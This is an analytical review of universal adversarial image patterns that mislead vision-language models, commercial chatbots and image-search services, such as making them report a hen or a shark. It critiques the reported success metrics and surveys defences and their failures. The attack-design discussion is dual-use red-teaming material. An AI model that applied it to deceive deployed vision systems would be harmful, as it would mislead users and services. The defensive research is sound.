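In a typical captioning model or chatbot, an image encoder turns a photograph into vectors, a small connecting network converts them into a form the language model accepts, and the language model writes the answer. The language model never receives the pixels, so if a pattern makes the encoder respond as it would to a shark, the language model is likely to write about a shark. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) points out that an attacker can therefore compute a perturbation on an open model and use it against any system with the same vision encoder. In the paper's example, a model describes a photograph of a tank as an ambulance.

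Many open models use a CLIP-type encoder. Huang and colleagues tested X-Transfer on four of them, but the four contain only two encoders. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA use OpenAI's CLIP, while MiniGPT-4 and BLIP2 use a larger model from EVA-CLIP, a CLIP variant trained differently. The surrogate pools included other EVA models but neither of these exact encoders. The attack therefore relies on separately trained encoders having learned similar features. This may also explain its effect on closed chatbots, but the companies don't publish enough detail to check.

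X-Transfer optimises CLIP's summary vector for the whole image, whereas LLaVA passes CLIP's vectors for individual patches to its language model. A pattern could therefore move the summary vector towards "shark" while many patch vectors still represent buildings.

### Two measures of a caption

An attack can spoil a caption without steering it towards the target, so the two effects need separate measures. (*VisInject* (2026) makes a similar distinction for universal attacks, between "disruption" and "injection".)

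For spoiling, Huang and colleagues use CIDEr, which compares a caption with several that people wrote for the same photograph. It counts phrases of one to four words and gives more weight to rare ones, so "suspension bridge" counts for more than "in the". If $g_n(c)$ is the vector of weighted counts of $n$-word phrases in caption $c$, and $s_1,\dots,s_m$ are the human captions, the score for length $n$ is

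$$\mathrm{CIDEr}_n(c)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(g_n(c),\,g_n(s_j)\big),$$

and the final score averages the four lengths. Huang and colleagues report the relative loss, so a fall from 100 to 30 is a loss of 70%. Any wrong caption can cause such a loss, whatever the attacker wanted.

For steering, they use BLEU-4, which compares the caption with the target sentence. If $p_n$ is the share of the caption's $n$-word phrases that also occur in the target, then

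$$\mathrm{BLEU\text{-}4}=B\,(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4},$$

where $B$ is a penalty for captions shorter than the target. Papers usually multiply the result by 100, so an exact copy scores 100.

With the target "A great white shark flying over a bridge", BLIP2 described a perturbed photograph of a city as "A photo of a shark flying over a city". The shares of the caption's one-, two-, three- and four-word phrases that match the target are 5/9, 3/8, 2/7 and 1/6, which gives a BLEU-4 score of about 32 out of 100. LLaVA's caption, "A shark is flying over a city", is just as close in meaning but scores zero on its own because it shares no four-word phrase with the target. Researchers often pool the counts over many captions so that one such zero doesn't decide the result, but BLEU-4 still penalises paraphrases heavily.

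### How much of the sentence reaches the caption

The table gives results for the pool of 64 encoders at ε = 12/255. The first three columns use photographs from MSCOCO. The last two show the relative loss of question-answering accuracy on OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, and VizWiz, whose photographs were taken by blind people. The targeted results are averages over ten target texts.

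| Model | Caption loss, untargeted pattern (%) | Caption loss, targeted pattern (%) | BLEU-4 with the target | OK-VQA loss, targeted (%) | VizWiz loss, targeted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | 53.3 | 70.7 | 17.8 | 41.0 | 41.8 |
| LLaVA | 29.6 | 45.9 | 14.2 | 18.9 | 15.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 28.6 | 40.2 | 11.3 | 18.7 | 11.6 |
| BLIP2 | 64.1 | 52.2 | 15.2 | 45.0 | 62.5 |

Targeted patterns reduce caption quality by 40% to 71%, but BLEU-4, which measures word overlap with the target sentence, stays between 11 and 18. Huang and colleagues write that the responses "closely match" the target, which these scores don't support. They don't report BLEU-4 for clean photographs, but ordinary captions should score near zero against a target sentence about a flying shark. The patterns therefore seem to steer the captions, although most of the target's wording is lost. Results vary between targets,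 with a standard deviation of 7 to 9 points.

In the published examples for the shark target, the captions from all four models mention a shark and three put it in the air, but none mentions a bridge or a great white. Most of the captions keep the city from the original photograph. For "The Godzilla is swimming in the harbour", two captions name Godzilla and the other two describe a monster. Huang and colleagues chose these examples, so typical captions may match the target less closely.

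A third target, "I am going to destroy all of your belongings", doesn't describe a scene. BLIP2 answered "I am of destruction" and MiniGPT-4 reported a sign with writing on it, while LLaVA described luggage and bags. CLIP can recognize words in pictures, so the picture that best matches such a sentence may be partly an image of its text. LLaVA's answer seems to reflect the idea of belongings as objects. The threat is lost in both cases, which fits the hypothesis that precise targets transfer poorly.

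Untargeted patterns can also produce consistent answers. Of twelve published answers to photographs with an untargeted pattern, eight mention a book or album cover. So even if several models give the same wrong answer, this does not show that an attacker can choose that answer.

The attack's effect depends on the rest of the model as well as the encoder. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA share an encoder and an image resolution, yet their targeted caption losses differ by 25 points. MiniGPT-4 and BLIP2 differ by 12 points, but they also use different resolutions, so the attacker must enlarge the pattern by different amounts.

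Increasing the pool from 16 to 64 encoders strengthens the attack more reliably in captioning than in question answering. On MSCOCO, the drop in caption scores under targeted attack grows by 2 to 10 points for all four models. In question answering, the drop in accuracy shrinks for BLIP2 on both datasets and for LLaVA on VizWiz, so the "consistent scaling" that Huang and colleagues describe doesn't hold there. They give no steering score for question answering because the answers are too short for BLEU-4, so those results show only that the models answered fewer questions correctly.

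CLIP models aren't automatically better surrogates than image classifiers. An untargeted pattern made with three ImageNet classifiers caused caption losses of 10% to 19% on MSCOCO. A pattern made with a single CLIP encoder caused larger losses on three of the models, at 12% to 34%, but slightly smaller losses on LLaVA. The large gains came from using many encoders.

### Chatbots that reported a hen

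Xu and colleagues tested UnivIntruder on three commercial chatbots. They applied the "hen" pattern at ε = 16/255 to what they describe as 100 random ImageNet photographs, asked each chatbot to classify each image concisely, and sorted the answers into five groups. The table gives the shares in percent, and the last two rows add up the relevant groups.

| Answer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
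|---|---|---|---|
| Hen only | 52 | 34 | 16 |
| Hen and the real object | 28 | 30 | 38 |
| Both, with the hen identified as an unnatural layer | 0 | 10 | 24 |
| Something else | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| The real object only | 16 | 20 | 18 |
| **Published success rate (first two rows)** | **80** | **64** | **54** |
| Any mention of a hen | 80 | 74 | 78 |
| Any mention of the real object | 44 | 60 | 80 |

GPT-4o and Claude mentioned a hen almost equally often, although GPT-4o appears much more resistant to the pattern in the published rates. The main difference was that GPT-4o still named the real object in 80% of its answers and recognised the hen as an overlay in 24%. All three models seem to have detected the pattern but interpreted it differently.

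An answer that names both the hen and the real object would be enough for an attacker who wants a search for hens to return the photograph, but not for one who wants to hide a monkey from a search for monkeys. If success means that the hen replaces the real object, the rates fall to 52%, 34% and 16%.

Xu and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's better performance to its design, which they say processes images and text together, whereas GPT-4 uses a separate image model. They don't test this explanation, and the comparison uses too few images to measure small differences reliably. The chatbot results may come from 50 images, since all 15 percentages in the sorted groups are even numbers, which would happen by chance only about once in 4,000 tests with 100 images. With 50 images, the 54% for GPT-4o would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

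The content of the original photograph can also help the attack. A small animal behind wire is probably easier to make a model mistake for a chicken than a lighthouse is. In the paper's main example, the photograph shows a squirrel monkey behind wire mesh, and GPT-4 reported a hen in a cage. Claude also reported a young chicken behind mesh when Xu and colleagues used FFT, a rival attack that succeeded against Claude on only 7% of images overall.

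### Image search

The same pattern affected four image-search services, with published success rates of 53% on Google, 68% on Taobao, 79% on JD and 84% on Baidu. Taobao and JD are Chinese shopping platforms. Xu and colleagues reported their findings to the companies behind the search services and chatbots.

These rates combine three kinds of result: the target itself, including synonyms and breeds; an object that looks like the target, such as a plate or purse with a hen pattern; and a related class, such as another bird. The success rate for the first kind alone was above 40% on all four services. The other two kinds therefore add at most 13 percentage points on Google and at most 44 on Baidu.

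Counting other birds also means that some photographs would qualify as successes before the attacker changed them. About 6% of ImageNet's classes are birds, so roughly six of 100 random photographs would show one. Xu and colleagues don't report the rate for clean photographs or say that they removed birds from the sample. The rival attacks scored 6% to 12% on Google, so much of their apparent success there could come from photographs that already showed birds.

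They suggest that Baidu was easiest to fool because it classifies the whole image, possibly with a model similar to CLIP. The other three services first detect an object and draw a box around it. Cropping to that box would remove part of the pattern and change its scale, although the random shifts and rescaling used when computing the pattern should make it less sensitive to these changes.

Huang and colleagues also tested the reverse search, in which a sentence retrieves photographs. They placed one perturbed photograph among the 3,900 images in their MSCOCO test set and searched for the target text with nine CLIP encoders. With the pool of 64, the perturbed photograph ranked 167th or 168th on average, where a random photograph would rank around 1,950th. This is a large improvement but still far below the first page of results. The average may also combine very good and very bad ranks.

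### Why the rates exceed 30%

At the same budget, UnivIntruder's top-1 success rate on ImageNet classifiers averaged only 30.4%. It seems strange that the pattern works twice as well on commercial systems that Xu and colleagues know much less about.

Much of the difference comes from scoring. Top-1 scoring counts only a classifier's first choice, while a chatbot can name two objects and still count as fooled. The top-5 rate, which also counts targets ranked second to fifth, is a closer match. It was 68.0% on the classifiers, while the published chatbot rates average 66%. Answers that named only the hen average 34%, close to the top-1 rate. The agreement is partly luck, since the measures in each pair aren't equivalent.

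The vocabulary of these systems probably also helps the attack. On ImageNet, classes similar to the target lower the attack's top-1 success rate, but they matter less here because a chatbot can say "chicken" and a search service can return a Wyandotte, a breed of chicken.

Scoring can't be the whole explanation, however, because the rival attacks didn't benefit from it. The table compares average success rates in percent at 16/255.

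| Attack | Classifiers, top-1 | Classifiers, top-5 | Four search services | Three chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivIntruder | 30.4 | 68.0 | 71 | 66 |
| CGNC | 28.5 | 56.9 | 16 | 4 |
| FFT | 16.5 | 33.2 | 17 | 8 |
| CleanSheet | 10.7 | 22.9 | 9 | 7 |

CGNC nearly matches UnivIntruder on ImageNet classifiers but almost never works on the chatbots. If loose scoring alone had raised UnivIntruder's success rate, it should have raised CGNC's as well. The rival methods used ImageNet-trained surrogates in the classifier tests, and presumably in the service tests too. Their perturbations may rely on features specific to models trained on ImageNet, while UnivIntruder's pattern uses features that CLIP shares with systems trained on captioned images.

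A single fixed pattern doesn't explain the advantage by itself, because CleanSheet also uses one and fails. UnivIntruder's strong random distortions may explain it, since they could help a pattern keep working after a service's unknown processing. Running CGNC with CLIP on the same services, or UnivIntruder without its distortions, would help separate these causes.

A smaller comparison, which gave individual examples but no success rates, also suggests that an attack can work even if its surrogate and target don't share an embedding space. The image-specific attack of Zhang, Jha and colleagues worked on two systems built on embeddings similar to its surrogate's, but failed on OpenAI's DALL·E 3 image generator and chatbot. UnivIntruder's pattern worked on all four systems.

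The choice of "hen" as the target also limits what the chatbot results can show. It was the most successful of the five ImageNet targets against classifiers, and Xu and colleagues don't report chatbot or search rates for any other target.

### Newer models and stricter scoring

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and GPT-4o date from 2023 and 2024, and their makers have released several generations of models since. For models from 2026, published success rates of universal patterns with text targets are hard to find, although some may exist.

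Some recent papers come close to testing a universal attack with a text-specified target on current models. Fang and colleagues (2026) studied universal image and text perturbations, but tested the older models Gemini 2.0, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026), the later version of the paper by Lu and colleagues, uses a photograph as the target. *DarkLLM* (2026) is probably the closest, because it uses a language model to turn written instructions into perturbations. Its captioning tests include GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, but it generates perturbations instead of reusing one fixed pattern. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but uses a separate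 perturbation for each pair of source and target images.

Attacks on single images give some idea of how newer models respond. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) introduces one such attack, PRAF-Attack, and compares it with the earlier M-Attack. Both use several CLIP encoders among their surrogates. An attack succeeds if the victim's answer scores above a similarity cut-off. The table gives targeted success rates in percent.

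| Victim model | PRAF-Attack, cut-off 0.8 | M-Attack, cut-off 0.8 | M-Attack, cut-off 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.3 | 22.4 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.7 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 29.9 | 7.7 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 25.5 | 5.7 | 0.7 |
| Claude 4.6 | 25.0 | 9.3 | 1.7 |
| Claude 4.7 | 30.7 | 13.2 | 2.0 |

GPT-5.4 is much harder to steer than GPT-4o, but newer models aren't always safer, since both attacks work better on Claude 4.7 than on Claude 4.6. Success rates depend as much on the similarity cut-off for counting an attack as successful as on the model. Raising the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.9 reduces M-Attack's success on GPT-4o from 22.4% to 6.4%, although the answers and their average similarity of 0.54 stay the same. Lu and colleagues used a cut-off of only 0.3 for their universal attack, so their success rates can't be compared directly with these.

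*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) adds a keyword check that, like the one by Lu and colleagues, doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. The check has three levels of strictness, and the strictest requires all the keywords. Every attack scores lower as the check gets stricter, and the ranking of attacks can change. The paper's own method, FRA-Attack, leads on GPT-5.4 at the loosest and strictest levels but not at the middle one.

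## Defences and how far they hold

### Adversarial training

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbed images instead of clean ones. Mądry and colleagues formulated it as two nested problems. If θ stands for the network's weights, training solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

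For each training image, the inner maximisation searches for the perturbation that most increases the loss on the correct label $y$, usually with several steps of projected gradient descent. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that perturbed image. With ten inner steps, each weight update takes about eleven forward and backward passes through the network instead of one.

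Adversarial training searches for the worst perturbation of each image within a fixed budget, and any universal pattern within that budget is one of the candidates. A network that withstands the worst perturbation for each image therefore also withstands the pattern. This argument doesn't cover patterns that exceed the budget, but Xu and colleagues found that adversarial training helps against those too. Their robust CIFAR-10 classifiers were trained with a budget of 8/255, while UnivIntruder's default is 32/255. The table gives the range, in percent, over all the robust models they tested.

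| Dataset | Robust models | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on perturbed images | Targeted success, top-1 | Average success on ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 83.5–95.5 | 55.7–63.5 | 14.7–30.4 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 63.6–85.2 | 28.8–44.2 | 16.2–44.7 | 94.5 |
| ImageNet | 8 | 72.6–81.5 | – | 5.9–12.2 | 67.1 |

Some of the CIFAR-10 models also use special architectures, self-training or ensembles, but all 13 rely on adversarial training.

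The attack still succeeds 15% to 30% of the time against robust models. Nearly all of this success comes from the pattern, because ordinary classifiers labelled fewer than 1% of the clean test images as ships. Ships make up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so Xu and colleagues must have left real ships out of the count. When the pattern fools a robust model, it tends to produce the intended label. For example, the accuracy of a model trained with a method called IKL fell from 92.2% to 62.2%, and the model labelled 23.1% of the images as ships.

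Models with higher clean accuracy tended to be less resistant to the attack. The three CIFAR-10 models with at least 95% clean accuracy all needed extra training data, and the attack succeeded against them on 26% to 30% of images. It succeeded on about 15% of images against the two most resistant models, which had clean accuracies of 83.5% and 89.7%.

On ImageNet, the robust models ranked "hen" first for at most 12.2% of images, but placed it in the top five for 14% to 47%. Among Swin transformers, the attack succeeded on 28% to 52% of images against ordinary models and about 7% against robust ones. This comparison is rough because the robust Swins were also larger. Their clean accuracy was 75% to 79%, compared with 81% to 84% for the ordinary Swins. UnivIntruder still beat all four rival attacks on seven of the eight robust ImageNet models, where none of the rivals exceeded 3%.

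Part of this protection may come from a mismatch between surrogate and victim. UnivIntruder's pattern comes from an ordinary CLIP model, which probably relies on fine details that adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues could still fool the retrained network on most images by recomputing their untargeted pattern on it. If an attacker expects a robust victim and uses a robust surrogate, the low rates in the table may not hold.

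### Robust versions of CLIP

Training a CLIP model from scratch in this way would cost even more, so researchers fine-tune the image encoder of a finished model. The first such method, TeCoA, treats CLIP as a zero-shot classifier. As *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) explains, it puts each class name into one fixed template and uses the resulting text embeddings both to compute the perturbations and to train against them. If $t_k$ is the text for class $k$, the inner problem is

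$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\log\frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(E_I(x+\delta),\,E_T(t_y))/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(E_I(x+\delta),\,E_T(t_k))/\tau}} .$$

FARE, a later method, uses neither labels nor text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder and trains the new one to give a perturbed image the embedding that the original gave the clean image:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \big\|E_I(x+\delta)-E_I^{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

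In both methods, training then changes the encoder's weights to reduce this maximum.

TeCoA only requires an image's embedding to be closer to the correct class name than to the others, so it can move embeddings far from their original positions if the ranking on its training classes holds. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports that TeCoA generalises poorly to other classification tasks and worsens the performance of larger models built on the encoder. FARE keeps the embeddings of clean images close to their original positions, so a language model trained on the original encoder can use the robust one with little loss in performance.

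Huang and colleagues tested X-Transfer on a TeCoA and a FARE encoder, both trained against perturbations of only 2/255, whereas the pixel-bounded attack patterns used 12/255. The table gives the untargeted success rate, which is the relative loss of zero-shot accuracy in percent, averaged over eight datasets. For ordinary encoders, the range covers patterns from the three surrogate pools.

| Perturbation | Ordinary CLIP encoders | TeCoA | FARE |
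|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-bounded (12/255) | 69.2–75.6 | 6.6 | 13.4 |
| Small total change | 74.0–89.7 | 27.0 | 58.3 |
| Patch | 49.9–96.0 | 95.8 | 96.2 |

Fine-tuning at 2/255 prevented most of the effect of a pattern six times as strong. Losses were above average in some cases, such as traffic signs, where FARE lost 33.0% of its accuracy and TeCoA 17.9%. TeCoA's losses were lower, but it may not classify more perturbed images correctly, because each percentage is relative to that encoder's own clean accuracy.

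The patch attack replaces part of the photograph instead of changing every pixel slightly, and the robust encoders were not trained against that kind of change. The patch seems to override the photograph completely. An encoder that gave every CIFAR-10 image the same label would be 10% accurate, and a fall from 90% to 10% is a relative loss of 88.9%. Huang and colleagues measured relative losses of 88.5% and 88.8%. The attack may succeed simply because the patch is large. A patch that covers most of the picture would defeat any encoder, and nothing strictly limits the patch's size. The optimisation only penalises large patches, and the penalty was three times weaker for the pool of 64 encoders than for the pool of 16.

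All of these patterns were untargeted, and the results may not hold for targeted ones. On OpenFlamingo, targeted patterns damaged captions more than untargeted ones. The surrogate pools also contained no adversarially trained encoders. An attacker could add TeCoA and FARE, which are public, and X-Transfer's selection rule would presumably choose them often because they are hard to fool.

Newer fine-tuning methods mainly change how training uses text. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) argues that TeCoA overfits and replaces its class templates with better text, while *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* uses richer descriptions so that the training perturbations don't depend on one wording. This matters for text-specified targets because an attacker can also choose among many wordings. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026)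 fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder once and swaps it into LLaVA. These papers measure accuracy on adversarial images across datasets or tasks, which is different from testing a universal pattern with a chosen target. *Robustness in Both Domains* also makes the text encoder robust, which could help against attacks that alter captions but not against an image pattern alone.

### Cleaning the image

A company that can't retrain its model can try to remove the perturbation from each incoming image, or its effect inside the network. Xu and colleagues tested three such defences:

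- DiffPure adds random noise to the image and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, ideally together with the perturbation.
- IG-Defense leaves the image alone and changes the activations of neurons that an importance ranking has marked as critical.
- TPAP takes a single signed gradient step on the image, intended to cancel whatever perturbation it contains.

The table compares the classifiers before and after each defence, in percent.

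| Dataset | Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on perturbed images | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DiffPure | 93.9 → 87.5 | 1.1 → 40.2 | 98.5 → 48.8 |
| | IG-Defense | 93.0 → 85.5 | 1.2 → 60.2 | 97.9 → 23.1 |
| | TPAP | 93.0 → 79.5 | 1.2 → 23.2 | 97.9 → 49.0 |
| ImageNet | DiffPure | 71.1 → 64.8 | 5.8 → 27.4 | 79.1 → 18.7 |
| | IG-Defense | 76.2 → 52.3 | 5.1 → 31.3 | 83.4 → 11.2 |
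| | TPAP | 69.8 → 32.4 | 7.5 → 5.2 | 70.6 → 0.6 |

TPAP is the worst of the defences on ImageNet, despite having the lowest targeted success rate, 0.6%. With TPAP, the classifier rarely labels perturbed images as hens, but it recognises even fewer of them correctly than it does without the defence, and it loses more than half of its accuracy on clean images. An attacker who only wanted to hide an object would therefore still succeed. DiffPure and IG-Defense recover the correct label for some images, but most perturbed ImageNet images are still misclassified.

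DiffPure probably works poorly against UnivIntruder because the attack's random transformations favour coarse patterns. Suppose the pattern brightens a block of 8 by 8 pixels by 32 levels, and DiffPure adds noise with a standard deviation of 64 levels. The noise is twice as large as the pattern at any single pixel, but averaged over the block's 64 pixels it shrinks to about 8 levels, so the brighter block stands out. The diffusion model may then preserve the block as part of the picture. Averaging does not make a perturbation that changes from one pixel to the next stand out in this way.

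These defences also affect every image, while most images that a service receives are presumably clean. On ImageNet, DiffPure costs 6.3 points of accuracy on clean images and gains 21.6 points on perturbed ones. It therefore raises overall accuracy only if more than

$$\frac{6.3}{6.3+21.6}\approx 23\%$$

of all incoming images carry the pattern. For IG-Defense the threshold is about 48%. The thresholds are lower on CIFAR-10, at 14% and 11%. A defender may still accept the cost if a targeted error is much worse than an ordinary one, but it would be better to clean only the images that need it.

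### Detecting perturbed images

To find those images, a defender can test how stable their embeddings are. Zhang, Jha and colleagues suggested this check for their image-specific attack. The defender changes an image slightly in $K$ ways, using transformations $T_1,\dots,T_K$, and computes a score such as

$$r(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{sim}\big(E_I(x),\,E_I(T_k(x))\big).$$

A photograph of a monkey should still look like a monkey after mild blurring, so its score should be high. If a perturbation depends on exact pixel values, blurring disrupts it and the score drops.

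The check didn't work against UnivIntruder. Xu and colleagues tried six transformations, including JPEG compression, blurring, colour changes and perspective distortion. With all six, the scores of clean and perturbed images overlapped so much that they were hard to tell apart.

The attack computed the pattern under random rotations, shifts, rescaling and mirroring, but this can explain at most part of why the pattern keeps working under the check's changes. The check also compresses, blurs and recolours images, which the attack did not do, and rotates them by up to 15 degrees, three times as far as the attack did. Coarse structure survives most of these changes anyway. A universal pattern may even stabilise the embedding if it dominates the encoder's response, as Zhang, Benz and colleagues found for classifiers. Some chatbots noticed the pattern as an overlay, so the image still contains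 clues that this check misses.

A defender could detect a fixed pattern because it repeats across images. Suppose a pixel's value varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 60. In an average of 1,000 photographs, this variation shrinks to about 1.9 levels, while a pattern at 16/255 shifts the average by up to 16 levels. A service that received 1,000 images with the same aligned pattern could estimate the pattern by averaging them, then look for it in new images. This wouldn't help against the first few images, an attacker who keeps changing the pattern, or a generator such as CGNC. None of the tests described here exploits the repetition.

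### Hiding the class names

Withholding the names of the victim's classes may be a weak defence against UnivIntruder. The attack needs these names for its negative concepts, but rewording them or adding 1,000 decoys hardly reduced its success, as described earlier.

Rewording fails because CLIP learned from captions that describe the same things in many ways. "Jet-powered aircraft" should have an embedding close to that of "airplane", so the attack still gets roughly the right direction. Fort's perturbations worked for synonyms of the target word, probably for the same reason. A rewording that misled CLIP would probably also confuse the company's customers.

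Decoys fail for a different reason. If the loss has no scale factor, the attack pushes against all names almost equally, and adding 1,000 random decoys from the same broad vocabulary as ImageNet's names hardly changes the average direction of that push. If the scale factor is large, only names close to the target matter, and a random decoy is rarely close to a target such as "hen".

Xu and colleagues tested only random decoys, and decoys chosen to resemble real classes might work better. If the list contained both "hen" and "female chicken" as separate classes, the attack would push the image away from a description of its own target. But an attacker could remove obvious synonyms, so the benefit might be small.

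In an appendix, Xu and colleagues still list label obfuscation, including coarser names, as a possible mitigation. Unlike paraphrases, coarser names remove information. If a service returned only "bird", an attacker couldn't tell whether its classifier separates hens from partridges. But the service would be less useful, and the attacker could guess the finer classes from a general vocabulary.

### Test-time defences for CLIP

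Since 2025, many papers have proposed defences that leave CLIP's weights unchanged. Test-time counterattack (TTC), from *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025), perturbs the incoming image again before classifying it. The defender looks for the change, usually limited to 4/255, that moves the embedding as far as possible from its current position:

$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le 4/255}\ \big\|E_I(x+\eta)-E_I(x)\big\|_2 .$$

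The defender doesn't need to know the correct label. If the attacker has pushed the image into a small region with a wrong label, moving it out of that region may be enough to restore the right one.

R-TPT instead adjusts the text prompt for each image. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) notes that this kind of defence takes substantial extra computation for every image. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) compares both with its own method, BaP, and several others. The next table shows some of the results as percentage accuracy on clean and then perturbed images. LPF is presumably a low-pass filter, which blurs out fine detail.

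| Defence | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1 / 0.6 | 93.4 / 1.1 | 65.0 / 0.1 |
| TTC | 54.7 / 35.8 | 94.1 / 18.4 | 71.0 / 7.0 |
| LPF | 64.2 / 43.2 | 94.3 / 71.0 | 72.8 / 40.3 |
| R-TPT | 71.2 / 60.0 | 90.2 / 82.1 | 65.7 / 58.3 |
| BaP | 65.9 / 60.7 | 93.2 / 53.7 | 62.3 / 28.6 |

These numbers are much better than those for DiffPure and TPAP against UnivIntruder, but the attack was probably easier to remove. An accuracy of about 1% without a defence suggests that the attacker computed a new perturbation for each image on the same CLIP model. The filter beats TTC on all three datasets, so much of the damage must come from fine detail. The same filter would remove less of a universal pattern built from coarse shapes. TTC might also be too weak, because a pattern at 12/255 could still contribute 8/255 at every pixel after a counterattack of 4/255.

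Some newer defences first decide whether an image needs correction. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) measures how much an image's embedding drifts when the defender adds noise. It uses this drift to set the strength of the correction, and combines it with a measure of how unstable the prediction is to decide whether to correct the image at all. It reports that this method beats the strongest earlier defence by up to 46.5 points and doesn't require knowing the attack's budget. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) also uses drift to decide when to apply existing defences such as TTC.

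Detecting adversarial images first would avoid having to clean every image, but it may miss the patterns these attacks use. In the detection test, UnivIntruder's images were about as stable as clean ones. That test didn't include added noise, so the newer defences might still do better, but a coarse pattern should also survive moderate noise.

### Larger models and informed attackers

For models that answer in text, *SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026) proposes smoothing the image slightly and then shifting, rotating or rescaling it. The proposal is based on an experiment with LLaVA, whose encoder divides an image into squares 14 pixels wide. In the paper's example, shifting a perturbed image by three pixels restored the correct answer, but shifting it by 14 didn't. A 14-pixel shift moves the perturbation by exactly one square, so it still lines up with the grid. Two other models showed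 the same pattern over a whole dataset.

The table compares SmoothShift with other defences on LLaVA, using CIDEr scores for MSCOCO captions and percentage accuracy on TextVQA, a test that requires reading text in photographs. The perturbations had a budget of 4/255. R-LLaVA-G is a robustly trained version of LLaVA, and total variation minimisation is an older smoothing method.

| Defence | Captions, clean | Captions, perturbed | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, perturbed |
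|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.1 | 15.0 | 48.6 | 10.9 |
| R-LLaVA-G | 106.9 | 76.5 | 25.3 | 14.9 |
| TTC | 111.1 | 37.0 | 47.3 | 15.2 |
| Total variation minimisation | 114.5 | 81.7 | 46.3 | 33.6 |
| SmoothShift | 114.3 | 101.9 | 45.8 | 42.4 |

SmoothShift recovers most of the performance lost to the attack and only slightly reduces performance on clean images. Robust training does worse, although the attack on it may have been stronger if it used the robust model's own gradients. Robust training also almost halves LLaVA's ability to read text.

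Chen and colleagues tested eight attacks, all of which compute perturbations for single images. There are good reasons to expect less protection against universal perturbations. In tests by Park and colleagues, universal patterns survived shifts better than single-image ones. X-Transfer's pool also includes encoders that divide images into squares 14, 16 or 32 pixels wide, so its pattern can't depend on a single grid.

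Direct tests of universal patterns against test-time defences are rare. Besides the tests by Xu and colleagues, Ishmam and colleagues tried LAMP against two older defences, and it still succeeded about 70% of the time. LAMP has no chosen target, so this result doesn't show whether the defences would stop an attacker from choosing the model's answer.

Most of these evaluations also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the defence. In the usual procedure, according to *Beyond False Stability*, researchers compute perturbations on the undefended CLIP model and only then switch on the defence. The paper describes this as realistic because the model is public and the defence isn't. Xu and colleagues appear to have used the same procedure. The assumption is fair for a first attack, but a defence that many companies use won't stay secret for long. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) notes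 that existing test-time defences remain vulnerable to attacks designed to get around them.

Chen and colleagues tested SmoothShift against attackers who know about it. These attackers include the defence when computing the gradient, average over its random choices and use an approximation for any step without a useful gradient. Chen and colleagues report that SmoothShift still works better than no defence against these attacks. UnivIntruder already averages its gradient over random shifts, rotations and changes of scale, so it accounts for much of this defence even when the attacker doesn't know about it.
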